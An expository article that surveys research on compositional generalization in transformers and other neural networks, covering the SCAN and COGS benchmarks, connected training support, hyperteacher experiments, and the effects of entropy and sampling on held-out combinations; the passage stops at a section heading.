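# Training-data statistics and compositional generalization in standard transformers

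## What compositional generalization is and why transformers were thought to lack it

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean can carry out "jump twice" the first time they hear it. A machine learning model generalizes compositionally if it behaves correctly on combinations that were absent from its training data but whose parts appeared there in other combinations. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do this. Between 2017 and 2020, several experiments suggested that they mostly could not, and the failures extended to transformers, the type of network used in today's large language models.

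The parts, called constituents, can be words, phrases, functions, facts or visual attributes, as long as they can combine with others. The toy grid below combines four verbs with three modifiers and has an extra column for the verb alone.

| | alone | twice | thrice | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | training | training | held out | training |
| run | training | training | training | held out |
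| look | training | held out | training | training |
| jump | training | held out | held out | held out |

The ten cells marked "training" form the training support, the set of combinations with a non-zero probability of appearing in training. The other six are for testing. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, write the condition as $\mathrm{supp}(P_{train}) \cap \mathrm{supp}(P_{test}) = \emptyset$, which means that no combination can appear in both training and testing. The process that generates the data determines the support, so a rare combination can be in the support but missing from a particular training file.

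Among the held-out combinations, "walk thrice" is easier than any with "jump". Training contains "walk" with two other modifiers and "thrice" with two other verbs, but it never contains "jump" with a modifier.

### Transformers and their training

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, that also carries information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. In self-attention, the network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Position $i$ then gives position $j$ the weight

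$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and its new vector is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), had six such layers in an encoder, which processes the input, and six in a decoder, which produces the output one token at a time. Many later language models keep only the decoder. Training adjusts the matrices to maximize the probability of the correct output given the input. Nothing in this procedure refers to verbs or modifiers, so if a trained network handles "twice" the same way after every verb, it learned to do so from examples.

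Those examples can show only the final answer or include the intermediate steps. Suppose the constituents are operations, called modules. "Filter" keeps only the vowels of a string, and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Applying filter and then shift turns "orange" into "oae" and then "pbf". A direct model trains on examples that give only "pbf", while a step-by-step model trains on examples that give "oae" first. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) compared the two formats under otherwise ordinary training and found that written steps helped with unseen compositions. A step-by-step model receives its own intermediate result as input, so it has to apply only one module at each step, whereas a direct model must carry out the whole chain in its internal computation.

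High accuracy on held-out data can be weak evidence of compositional generalization, because developers normally withhold examples at random, and those examples can use the same combinations as the training data. The small transformers of Pruthi and colleagues reached 90–100% accuracy on new input strings when the sequence of modules had occurred in training. An example is applying filter-then-shift to "banana" after training on "orange". Applying shift-then-filter when no training example had the modules in that order is a different skill, and only a test with held-out combinations measures it.

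### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the idea that networks of simple linked units are good models of the mind. They observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. The ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others, which they called systematicity. Somebody who had learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book would lack systematicity, because it is possible to learn any page without the rest.

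Their explanation was that sentences have constituents, and that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every sentence in which it occurs. They then applied the same argument to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share parts. In their view, representations in the networks of the day had no such parts, and a network could have a unit for one of these thoughts without having a unit for the other. They therefore concluded that the mind is not a network of this kind.

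Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a classical symbol system. They objected that the architecture does not guarantee systematic behavior, which leaves open whether a network might learn it. They also criticized learning in networks for being sensitive to frequency, with connection weights that come to reflect the statistics of the training experience. If they were right about this sensitivity, how systematic a network becomes should depend on what its training data contain, which an experimenter can vary.

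Robert Hadley later distinguished degrees of systematicity. According to *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025), Hadley calls a system weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences only when every constituent has appeared during training in every position it may occupy. A strongly systematic system correctly handles constituents in positions where they never appeared during training.

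### SCAN and the "jump" test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, brought the question to modern networks with a benchmark called SCAN. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example:

`jump opposite left and walk thrice` → `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`

In the best-known test, "add jump", networks train on "jump" only as a one-word command, alongside the full range of commands for the other verbs, and are then tested on the composed "jump" commands. Lake and Baroni gave the networks ample practice with the word itself by making the bare command "jump" about a tenth of all training presentations. Their networks were recurrent, an older type that processes a sentence word by word. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) and *Can Transformers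 Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) give corresponding figures for transformers without pre-training.

| What the test holds out | Best recurrent network, Lake and Baroni | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of commands | 99.8% | 100% (Chaabouni and colleagues) |
| Composed uses of "turn left" | 90.3% | 99.6% (Furrer and colleagues) |
| Composed uses of "jump" | 1.2% | 1.0% (Furrer and colleagues); 3.4% (Chaabouni and colleagues) |
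| Commands that need longer action sequences | 20.8% | 0% (Furrer and colleagues) |

The random split contains new combinations, but their pieces are common in training, much like "walk thrice" in the grid. The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative because the two tests have the same design. Lake and Baroni explained it by pointing out that the action LTURN appears in the output of many other commands, such as "walk left", so training contains direct evidence of how it combines, while JUMP appears only in the output of the bare command. They also inspected one network's internal vectors and found that it had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. "Run" lay close to "look" and "walk" (similarities of 0.73 and 0.65), while the nearest neighbor of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

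Transformers' low "jump" score was consistent across studies. Chaabouni and colleagues got only 3.4% with the best of the settings they tried. Scores varied more on the SCAN test of commands that combine "around" with "right", which never occur together in that test's training set. Chaabouni and colleagues' transformer scored 97.6%, compared with 53.3% in the table compiled by Furrer and colleagues.

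### COGS, and new words versus new structures

SCAN covers a tiny fragment of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a benchmark with a wider range of grammar, in which the model translates a sentence into a logical form:

`A hedgehog ate the cake` → `*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The agent is the one who eats, the theme is what the agent eats, and the asterisk marks a noun with "the". The training set has 24,155 examples and leaves deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject, but the test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. The test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap.

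Kim and Linzen divided these into two classes. Lexical generalization uses a familiar word in a familiar structure where that word did not appear in training, as with the hedgehog. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. In structural generalization, the arrangement of phrases is new. For example, training includes "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "the cake on the plate" is the object, but no sentence with that kind of phrase as its subject. The test includes "The cake on the table burned". In two further structural cases, clauses or prepositional phrases are nested more deeply than in any training sentence.

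All the networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences. On the held-out combinations, the transformer averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of six points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Its accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. Since three of the 21 kinds are structural, it must have averaged only about 40% on the lexical ones. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Raising the number of example sentences per word from one to 100 helped considerably on the lexical cases, the only ones the change applied to.

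The zeros on structural generalization were partly due to output length and notation. Deeper nesting also means longer output, and even on ordinary test sentences the transformer scored only 13% when the logical form exceeded 95 tokens. About nine in ten of the errors on deeper nesting were outputs that stopped too early. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three incidental details of the notation for COGS logical forms also greatly affect scores.

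### Two explanations

Kim and Linzen blamed the architecture. Many functions fit any training set, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some of them over others. On this account, transformers lack a bias toward solutions that reuse constituents, and the remedy is to build one in. Several groups did so for SCAN. One design, which Wold and colleagues use as a comparison, pools each verb's representation with those of all the other verbs, using a list the researchers write by hand. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that "jump" and "walk" are interchangeable. Most of the specialized methods that Furrer and colleagues list score between 87% and 100% on "add jump", though one of the best did worse than an ordinary transformer on a larger benchmark of database questions.

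A standard transformer has no component designed to enforce compositional structure, such as a hand-written list of interchangeable words, a built-in grammar, or separate channels for a word's identity and its role in the sentence. Standard transformers can differ in their number of layers and parameters, position encoding, optimizer, and whether they have an encoder and a decoder or only a decoder. Kim and Linzen's transformer had two encoder layers, two decoder layers and 9.5 million parameters, while Pruthi and colleagues mostly used three layers and varied the position encoding. Such choices can change the results, but none of them specifies which constituents are interchangeable.

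The rival explanation is that the training sets lacked the evidence needed to learn the general rule. In "add jump", the rule "twice repeats any verb" and the rule "twice repeats walk, run and look" fit the training data equally well. Chaabouni and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, nothing in such data requires a model to answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. People choose the general rule, but they have a lifetime of experience with other language.

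Lake and Baroni tested this objection by adding composed "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with eight of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. They took the gradual increase as a sign that the network had not learned a rule, since a rule-based system should need very few examples. That is a fair point about how the network learns, but changing the data alone still raised accuracy from about 1% to 88%.

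Pre-training gives similar evidence for transformers. Furrer and colleagues trained a small version of T5, a general-purpose transformer, on SCAN from scratch, and it scored 1.4% on "add jump". The same network scored 84.1% when it had first learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text, and a larger version reached 99.5%. The architecture therefore does not prevent success on this test. But pre-training lowered accuracy on longer action sequences.

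The dispute over structural generalization has lasted longer. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) discuss a proposal by Geiger and colleagues that a fair training set must show each operation with every kind of argument it takes in the test. None of the three structural cases in COGS meets that standard. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict and attribute transformers' failures on these cases to the small variety of structures in the training set. They also regard the conditions under which transformers generalize compositionally as an open question.

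The two explanations are compatible, because a learner with a stronger bias needs less evidence. The early low scores fit either one, since they come from small networks trained from scratch on artificial datasets that each left out particular combinations. Distinguishing the explanations requires experiments that keep the network fixed and change which combinations the training set contains.

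## Which combinations the training set must contain

A network cannot learn what "jump" means from data in which the word never occurs. A training set therefore needs at least compositional support, meaning that every constituent appears in at least one training combination. With four verbs and four modifiers, four well-chosen commands out of the 16 possible are enough for compositional support.

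Compositional support is often not enough in practice. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robots trained on small sets of tasks did poorly on new combinations even though every instruction value appeared at least once in training. Training on a quarter of the 64 possible tasks, chosen so that the values also occurred together in the relevant pairs, gave 78.2% success on new combinations. Training on all 64 gave 78.6%.

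A stricter condition is that the training set has connected support. Two combinations are linked if they share a constituent, and the support is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of training combinations. For example, a chain through "run twice" joins "walk twice" to "run left". If "walk" and "run" occur only with "twice" and "thrice", while "look" and "jump" occur only with "left" and "right", then every word appears in training, but the support is not connected because no chain joins the two groups.

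### An example with an additive rule

A small example shows why the missing link matters. Let the output for a pair $(a, b)$ be $u(a) + v(b)$, where $u$ and $v$ are unknown functions with four possible inputs each. In the table below, $u$ takes the values 0, 10, 20 and 30, and $v$ takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The bold cells are the training set.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | $b_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
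| $a_1$ | **1** | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| $a_2$ | **11** | **12** | 13 | 14 |
| $a_3$ | 21 | 22 | **23** | **24** |
| $a_4$ | 31 | 32 | **33** | **34** |

The eight training cells include every row and every column, so they have compositional support, but they form two separate blocks. Adding 5 to $u(a_3)$ and $u(a_4)$ and subtracting 5 from $v(b_3)$ and $v(b_4)$ doesn't change the lower block, because the changes cancel, or the upper block, which doesn't use these values. But it changes all eight answers outside the blocks. For example, the answer for $(a_1, b_3)$ falls from 3 to −2, and the answer for $(a_3, b_1)$ rises from 21 to 26. Any number would work in place of 5, so infinitely many choices of $u$ and $v$ fit the training data, and more examples from the same eight cells would not help.

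Seven cells are enough if they are connected. The cells 12 and 34 are redundant because the rest of each block determines them (12 = 11 + 2 − 1). We can replace both with the single cell $(a_2, b_3)$, whose value is 13. The shift by 5 would then turn 13 into 8 and contradict the training data. The remaining answers follow by addition and subtraction. For example, $(a_1, b_3)$ is 1 + 13 − 11 = 3. In general, a connected set on a grid of $p$ rows and $q$ columns needs at least $p + q - 1$ cells, so a 100 by 100 grid needs only 199 of its 10,000 cells.

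This calculation assumes the additive rule. A lookup table with 16 independent entries could fit the seven cells and hold any values in the other nine. The same holds for networks, because the training loss alone cannot single out the compositional solution (*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, 2025).

SCAN illustrates that a model can fail on a new combination even when its training data are sufficient to determine the answer. In the toy grid of commands, the bare command "jump" shares a column with the bare commands "walk", "run" and "look", so the ten training cells are connected. If each word made its own fixed contribution to the output, those cells would determine the output for "jump twice". Transformers trained from scratch on the real "add jump" test still failed almost completely.

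Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of training data separately from the share of combinations it covered, and found that wider coverage, not more data, drove compositional generalization in vision models. With wider coverage, the models also came to represent each image as a sum of components, one per concept. The researchers proved that this additive structure allows perfect generalization from a few combinations, but found only partial signs of it in two widely used pretrained models, DINO and CLIP.

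*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar effect in image diffusion models. With four shapes and eight colors, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 38.4% when training covered a quarter of the pairs to 100% when it covered three quarters. At half coverage, four of five random choices of training pairs gave 100% and the other gave 87.5%, which suggests that the number of pairs matters more than which ones they are. But a quarter of the pairs is only eight, and connecting all four shapes and eight colors takes at least 11. The training set with the lowest score therefore cannot be connected, and part of the rise may be due to connection.

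### Where the condition comes from

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, introduced connected support for a harder case, in which the constituents combine inside a nonlinear network. They used a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. A "teacher" hypernetwork defines the tasks, and a "student" learns them from examples. The teacher has $M$ modules, each a matrix of weights $\Theta^{(m)}$, and a task is a list of numbers $z$ that specifies how much of each module to use. The teacher's output for an input $x$ is

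$$f_z(x) = a^\top \psi\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)} \Theta^{(m)} x\right),$$

where $\psi$ is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $a$ is a set of output weights shared by all tasks. The student has the same form. It receives inputs and outputs but not $z$, so it has to fit its own list of numbers for each task.

In the paper's main example, the teacher has six modules and every task uses two. Training covers the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. The student can fit all of these perfectly and still fail on the pair 1–6, because no training task combines any of modules 1, 2 and 3 with any of modules 4, 5 and 6. Adding the pair 3–4 to the training set solves the problem.

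The failure arises because the order of a network's hidden neurons has no effect on its output. Take a teacher with two modules and two hidden neurons. The first neuron has weights $A$ in module 1 and $B$ in module 2, and the second has weights $C$ and $D$. If each training task uses only one module, a student can pair $A$ with $D$ and $C$ with $B$ without making any errors. A task that uses both modules exposes the difference:

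$$\text{teacher: } \psi((A+B)\cdot x) + \psi((C+D)\cdot x)$$
$$\text{student: } \psi((A+D)\cdot x) + \psi((C+B)\cdot x)$$

The swapped neurons play the same role as the constant 5 in the grid. A training task that uses both modules would rule out the swap.

Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also perform every other combination perfectly, under these main assumptions:

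- The training tasks have compositional and connected support.
- The training inputs cover the whole input space.
- The student has exactly as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher, and no more modules than there are input values.
- The modules are not degenerate (for example, no two hidden neurons have proportional weights within a module), and the numbers in $z$ vary smoothly within each group of training tasks.

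The number of training tasks needed grows linearly with the number of modules, although the number of combinations grows exponentially. If any one of compositional support, connected support or the matching number of neurons is dropped, there are counterexamples even when the other assumptions hold. For example, a student with three hidden neurons can fit connected data from a one-neuron teacher perfectly and still get a new combination wrong. In experiments, making the student slightly larger than the teacher helped, but students trained on all-or-nothing module choices recovered the modules noticeably less well once they had more than eight times the teacher's hidden neurons and twice its modules.

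Connection also mattered in a task not built from a teacher network. A simulated agent collected colored objects, and its reward for each color was the sum of up to three of eight "preferences." Splitting the preferences into separate clusters during training increased the hypernetworks' error on new combinations. Splitting them can also reduce the number of training combinations, but here that number was comparable with and without the split.

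These results did not show whether an ordinary network could do the same. On tasks from a teacher network, two methods without a modular architecture failed on new combinations whether or not the training data had compositional support.

### Ordinary networks on the same kind of task

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, NeurIPS 2025) tests networks that are not hypernetworks. Its main experiments use multilayer perceptrons, not transformers. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of layers in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. It has no attention, but a transformer's feed-forward networks are small multilayer perceptrons.

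They define a compositional task family by three things: a distribution of inputs, a distribution of task descriptions $z$ that each select up to $K$ of $M$ modules, and a rule $C$ that turns each description into a function. The rule must meet two conditions:

- Different descriptions give different functions, so every selected module makes a difference.
- The shortest program that implements $C$ grows more slowly than exponentially as $K$ increases.

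The condition on program length excludes families in which each combination has its own arbitrary meaning, as idioms do, because a program for those would need a separate entry for every combination. The definition also covers tasks outside language, such as visual scenes, where the modules are objects and a rule combines them into a scene. A model generalizes compositionally on such a family if some training set with fewer than exponentially many tasks exists for which the best fit to the training tasks is also the best fit to all tasks.

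Most of the experiments use "hyperteacher" tasks, which follow the formula above with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs. Each selected module has a strength between 0.5 and 1. The perceptron usually had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and received the input together with an encoding of the task. Redhardt and colleagues held out some tasks and measured performance on them with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output.

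Performance on held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew, whether the increase came from more modules, more modules per task or a smaller held-out share. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules and 906,192 ways to choose six of 32, but the number of training tasks needed to exceed an $R^2$ of 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, even though they have more room to memorize the training tasks.

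How the task was described mattered little. The six encodings included the raw list of module strengths, a scrambled version of that list, a sentence and a set of worked examples. With 16 modules and three per task, all six reached an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out tasks, though some needed a larger network. The earlier failures of ordinary architectures therefore don't show that a network needs built-in modules to work out a task from examples.

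### What different gaps in the data do

Redhardt and colleagues then changed which tasks the training set contained, again with 16 modules and three per task.

| Training set | Which tasks it contains | Compositional and connected? | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random selection | Yes | Good performance |
| Balanced | A selection in which all modules are equally frequent | Yes | Good performance |
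| Non-compositional | No task with one particular module | No | Worse |
| Disconnected | Two groups of modules, with no task that mixes them | No | Worse |
| Popular modules | Only tasks with at least one module from a small popular set | Yes | No problem |
| Unpopular modules | All tasks without certain modules, plus about one task for each of those modules | Yes | Noticeable drop |

Redhardt and colleagues extend the argument about swapped neurons to any learner, so the drop with a disconnected set does not depend on the type of network. If the training tasks are disconnected, two different hyperteachers can produce exactly the same training data and disagree about the held-out tasks. A learner that sees only these data cannot tell which hyperteacher produced them, so any answer it gives where they disagree will be wrong for at least one. It might still guess correctly, but a larger network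 or more examples of the same tasks cannot guarantee success. The same data could be sufficient, however, if something else ruled out one of the two hyperteachers.

The last two rows of the table show that meeting both conditions is not enough. Making some modules popular leaves the data very uneven but causes no problem, because the less popular modules still appear in many different combinations. Making one module unpopular does cause a problem, because that module appears in only about one combination. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorize a module it sees in a small, fixed number of tasks, so it has less need to learn how the module combines with others. "Jump" in SCAN fits this description because it is frequent in training but always appears as the same bare command. Counting how often a constituent occurs can therefore fail to reveal the problem, and so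 might an overall measure of evenness such as the entropy of the training distribution.

### Why a general solution can be small

A network that memorized every task separately would need to grow exponentially with the number of modules per task. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a multilayer perceptron can do much better. For weights, inputs and module strengths within fixed bounds, some perceptron with ReLU approximates the hyperteacher to within an error $\varepsilon$ using

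$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M\right)$$

neurons. In other words, for a fixed error and a teacher whose layers have a fixed size, the number of neurons grows only linearly with the number of modules.

The proof constructs the network. Its first layer adds up the selected modules, weighted by their strengths, which takes a number of neurons proportional to $M$. The network must then multiply these combined weights by the input, which a perceptron cannot do directly. But multiplication reduces to squaring, because

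$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4},$$

and ReLU neurons can approximate a square with short straight segments. Halving the length of the segments divides the error by four, which is where the $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ comes from. Another layer adds up the products. The construction needs only one multiplication circuit for each weight of the combined network, however many modules went into it.

The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training finds it. Redhardt and colleagues leave open the conditions under which gradient descent would reach it. They cite earlier evidence that training tends to favor simple solutions. This might explain their experimental results, since the general solution becomes much simpler than memorization as the family grows. Schug and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit, because it assumes a student that already fits the training tasks perfectly.

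The networks' hidden activations give some evidence that successful training finds the constituents. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict each module's strength from a weighted sum of these activations, and tested it on held-out tasks. When the task description consisted of worked examples, a linear decoder recovered nothing useful from the description itself ($R^2$ of −0.23) but most of the information from the network's third layer ($R^2$ of 0.90). The network had apparently converted the examples into a simple list of modules.

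Networks with higher decoder accuracy also performed better on new combinations. Across networks of different sizes, decoder accuracy explained 84–93% of the variance in performance, depending on the encoding. Unsuccessful networks lost the list of module strengths in their deeper layers, even when they received it directly. In four image-generation models tested on 27 kinds of prompt, such as an animal wearing a particular garment, decoder accuracy explained less of the variance in success (49–76%).

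This correlation does not establish that linear representations cause success. Redhardt and colleagues proved that if a model performs nearly all tasks correctly and the tasks differ enough, some decoder can recover the constituents from the task encoding. That decoder need not be linear or work on the hidden layers.

### Results for transformers

In an appendix, Redhardt and colleagues report training a small decoder-only transformer, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, on hyperteacher tasks with 8 to 32 modules. The transformer read the module strengths, followed by the input, and predicted the output. As with the perceptrons, training on more tasks improved performance on held-out ones. The transformer needed fewer distinct training tasks than the perceptron to reach an $R^2$ of 0.95, so the architecture affected how much data was necessary, even though neither network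 had a component designed for composition.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (*Assign and Add*, 2026) offer a possible reason why transformers can succeed on combinations absent from training. They trained small transformers to assign numbers to variables and add the numbers in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as on a clock. The models handled combinations of variables and numbers that they had not seen in training. They used the same internal circuit for addition whether a number appeared directly or through a variable, so they could use what the circuit had learned from one form on the other.

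The hyperteacher experiments with transformers varied the number of training tasks and the share held out, but not the type of support. They therefore do not show whether a few rarely combined modules would harm a transformer as much as a perceptron. The argument about disconnected data still applies, since it covers any learner. The transformer also received the module strengths as explicit numbers, whereas a language model has to identify the constituents from text. Pruthi and colleagues relate compositional and connected support to their own condition for transformers that carry out chains of operations, where the order of the modules also matters.

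## How evenly constituents are spread over the examples

A training set can include every constituent and still use some of them a thousand times as often as others. Sampling constituents evenly, so that each appears equally often, helped transformers in some experiments, but in others a transformer learned to combine operations only when the sampling was strongly uneven.

### Entropy in two-clause commands

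Wold and colleagues studied evenness with a version of SCAN that has eight verbs instead of four. Every command joins two clauses with "and" or "after", as in "squat twice and crawl opposite left". During training, one verb never appears in the first clause of an "and" command. If that verb is "jump", the training set can contain "walk and jump" but not "jump and walk". In the test, "jump" is always in the first clause.

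The experiments vary how often each verb appears in the second clause. Wold and colleagues measure the evenness of this distribution by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log_2 p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of training commands that have verb $v$ in the second clause. Entropy is zero if one verb takes every command, and it is highest if all verbs are equally common.

| Verbs in the second clause during training | Entropy |
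|---|---|
| "Jump" in every command | 0 bits |
| "Jump" in half, the other seven verbs in 1/14 each | about 2.4 bits |
| All eight verbs in 1/8 each | 3 bits |

The middle value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 7 \cdot \tfrac{1}{14}\log_2 14 \approx 2.4$ bits. Even at 3 bits, the test requires compositional generalization, because "jump" never appears in the first clause in training.

At zero entropy, if "and" is the only conjunction, the training data do not determine what "and" and "jump" mean. Every training command then ends in "and jump", with or without a modifier, so the two words always occur together. The data fit the correct reading, but they also fit one in which "and" means JUMP and "jump" means nothing. The test command "jump and jump" produces two jumps on the correct reading and one on the other. As with the disconnected grid, more examples of the same kind would not rule out the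 wrong reading.

Wold and colleagues therefore kept both conjunctions but changed which clause lacks "jump" in the "after" commands used for training. It is now missing from the second clause, which is where the test puts it. At zero entropy, the training set contains both "walk and jump" and "jump after walk". The action JUMP accompanies the word "jump" with either conjunction, so the meaning of "jump" can be separated from the meanings of "and" and "after". JUMP still comes last in every training output, since "jump after walk" means walking first, but the test requires it to come first.

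### Two ways to raise the entropy

Wold and colleagues compared two of the many ways to reach a given entropy. Mixing starts with "jump" in the second clause of every command, then replaces a growing share of these commands with ones that use the other seven verbs equally. Adding verbs starts the same way but introduces one new verb at a time, giving all the verbs included so far equal shares. At 2 bits, mixing leaves "jump" with about 63% of the commands and each other verb with about 5%. Adding verbs gives "jump" and three others 25% each, and the remaining four never appear in the second clause.

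The transformer was an encoder-decoder with two or three layers. Wold and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which processes short windows of neighboring words) and the specialized network with the hand-written list of verbs. They averaged the results over five runs.

| | Mixing | Adding verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer at 2 bits | Close to 100% | About 80% |
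| Recurrent and convolutional networks | Below the transformer at every entropy level | Similar to the transformer, with the convolutional network best on average |
| Network with interchangeable verbs built in | Solves every level | Solves every level |

All three standard networks improved as entropy rose and did poorly at 1 bit. The specialized network succeeded even at 0 bits, so the training data were sufficient for a model that already treated verbs as interchangeable. The standard networks had to learn that verbs are interchangeable from the examples, and evenly spread verbs gave them more evidence for it.

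The transformer's two scores at 2 bits also show that entropy alone does not determine accuracy. One likely reason for the gap is that the test uses all eight verbs equally in the other clause. When training used only four verbs there, half of the test commands contain a second verb, besides "jump", in an unfamiliar position. A score of 80% still means that the transformer answered at least 60% of those harder commands correctly. Unlike the transformer, the recurrent and convolutional networks improved more from 1 to 2 bits when the increase came from adding verbs.

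Wold and colleagues tested whether greater evenness helped only because it came with more varied examples. They trained the transformer on 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 different commands at each entropy level, with the same number of training steps. Accuracy rose with entropy in all three cases and hardly depended on the number of commands. Larger models did no better. They infer that more data or a larger model of the same kind would not fix the failures at low entropy, but a twofold range of dataset sizes is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

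Absolute position encodings, which give each position its own vector, worked better at every entropy level than rotary encodings or disentangled attention, both of which represent relative distances between words. All three methods came close to perfect accuracy at high entropy. The choice of encoding therefore changed how evenly constituents had to be spread, but a more even spread helped with all three.

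### Uniform inputs can give uneven practice

In Wold and colleagues' task, the verbs are the constituents, so sampling them evenly gives the model equal practice with each. In other tasks, the constituents are skills that only some inputs require. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters to sort four numbers. Sorting combines several skills, since the network should compare the numbers' lengths first, then their first digits if the lengths are equal, and so on.

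When every training number was drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999, the network soon reached perfect accuracy on test lists drawn the same way, but it did much worse on lists that required a particular skill. Its accuracy stalled at around 70% when four-digit numbers differed only in their last digit, and stayed below 10% when the list contained one number of each length, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920.

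The arithmetic of uniform sampling explains why these skills got so little practice. Nine in ten of the numbers from 0 to 9,999 have four digits, and only one in a thousand has a single digit. A list with one number of each length therefore has a probability of

$$4! \times 0.9 \times 0.09 \times 0.009 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0000175,$$

or about one in 57,000. Only about one list in 170 contains any two numbers that match in everything but the last digit. These lists lie within the training support, so the network failed on rare cases and not on excluded combinations. An ordinary random test set could not reveal the failure, because the same lists are just as rare there.

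Zhao and colleagues then changed the sampling to balance the skills. Each number was equally likely to have three or four digits, and the numbers in a list were equally likely to have zero, one or two leading digits guaranteed to match. The network now learned to handle lengths early and the separate digits later, mostly in parallel. Its error rate on lists of this kind was 1.7%.

Balancing still did not make the network combine the skills reliably. It sometimes swapped digits between numbers, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. These errors occurred in 6.6% of lists where sorting two numbers by their second digits would give the opposite order from sorting them by their fourth digits, compared with 3.6% where the two orders matched. Training on more skills at once also slowed learning. The network took 310 training steps to reach 80% accuracy on first digits, but 130 when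 all the numbers had four digits, so that it did not need to compare lengths.

### How many examples each part needs

An earlier experiment suggests that the rarest constituents can determine whether a network succeeds at all. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) generated 2,800 random finite-state transducers, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves the machine from one internal state to another and makes it write an output symbol. These moves, called transitions, are the constituents, and a new string can combine familiar transitions in a new order.

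The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network, not a transformer. For each machine, it was trained on 80% of a dataset that usually had 20,000 input-output pairs and tested on the rest. It typically either learned the machine completely or failed outright. Success required roughly 400 training examples for each transition. In the few cases of partial success below that threshold, the correct answers came from transitions near the start of the machine, which had enough examples.

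With a fixed number of examples, a threshold like this favors even coverage, since extra instances of common transitions cannot make up for too few instances of rare ones. Larger machines have more transitions, so the same data contains fewer instances of each on average. With ten input symbols, a machine with 30 states can have 300 transitions, and accuracy fell sharply at around that size.

The figure of 400 does not hold in general. A larger LSTM needed fewer examples per transition, and SCAN did not fit the pattern. As a transducer, SCAN has 7,728 states, far too many for 20,000 examples to cover, yet the network learned a random split of it almost perfectly. Valvoda and colleagues point out that a very small grammar generates the SCAN commands. The single grammar rule for "twice", for example, corresponds to many transitions in the transducer. Each example therefore gives practice in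 a rule that applies across many states, so counting transitions greatly overstates how many separate things the network has to learn.

### When uneven sampling works better

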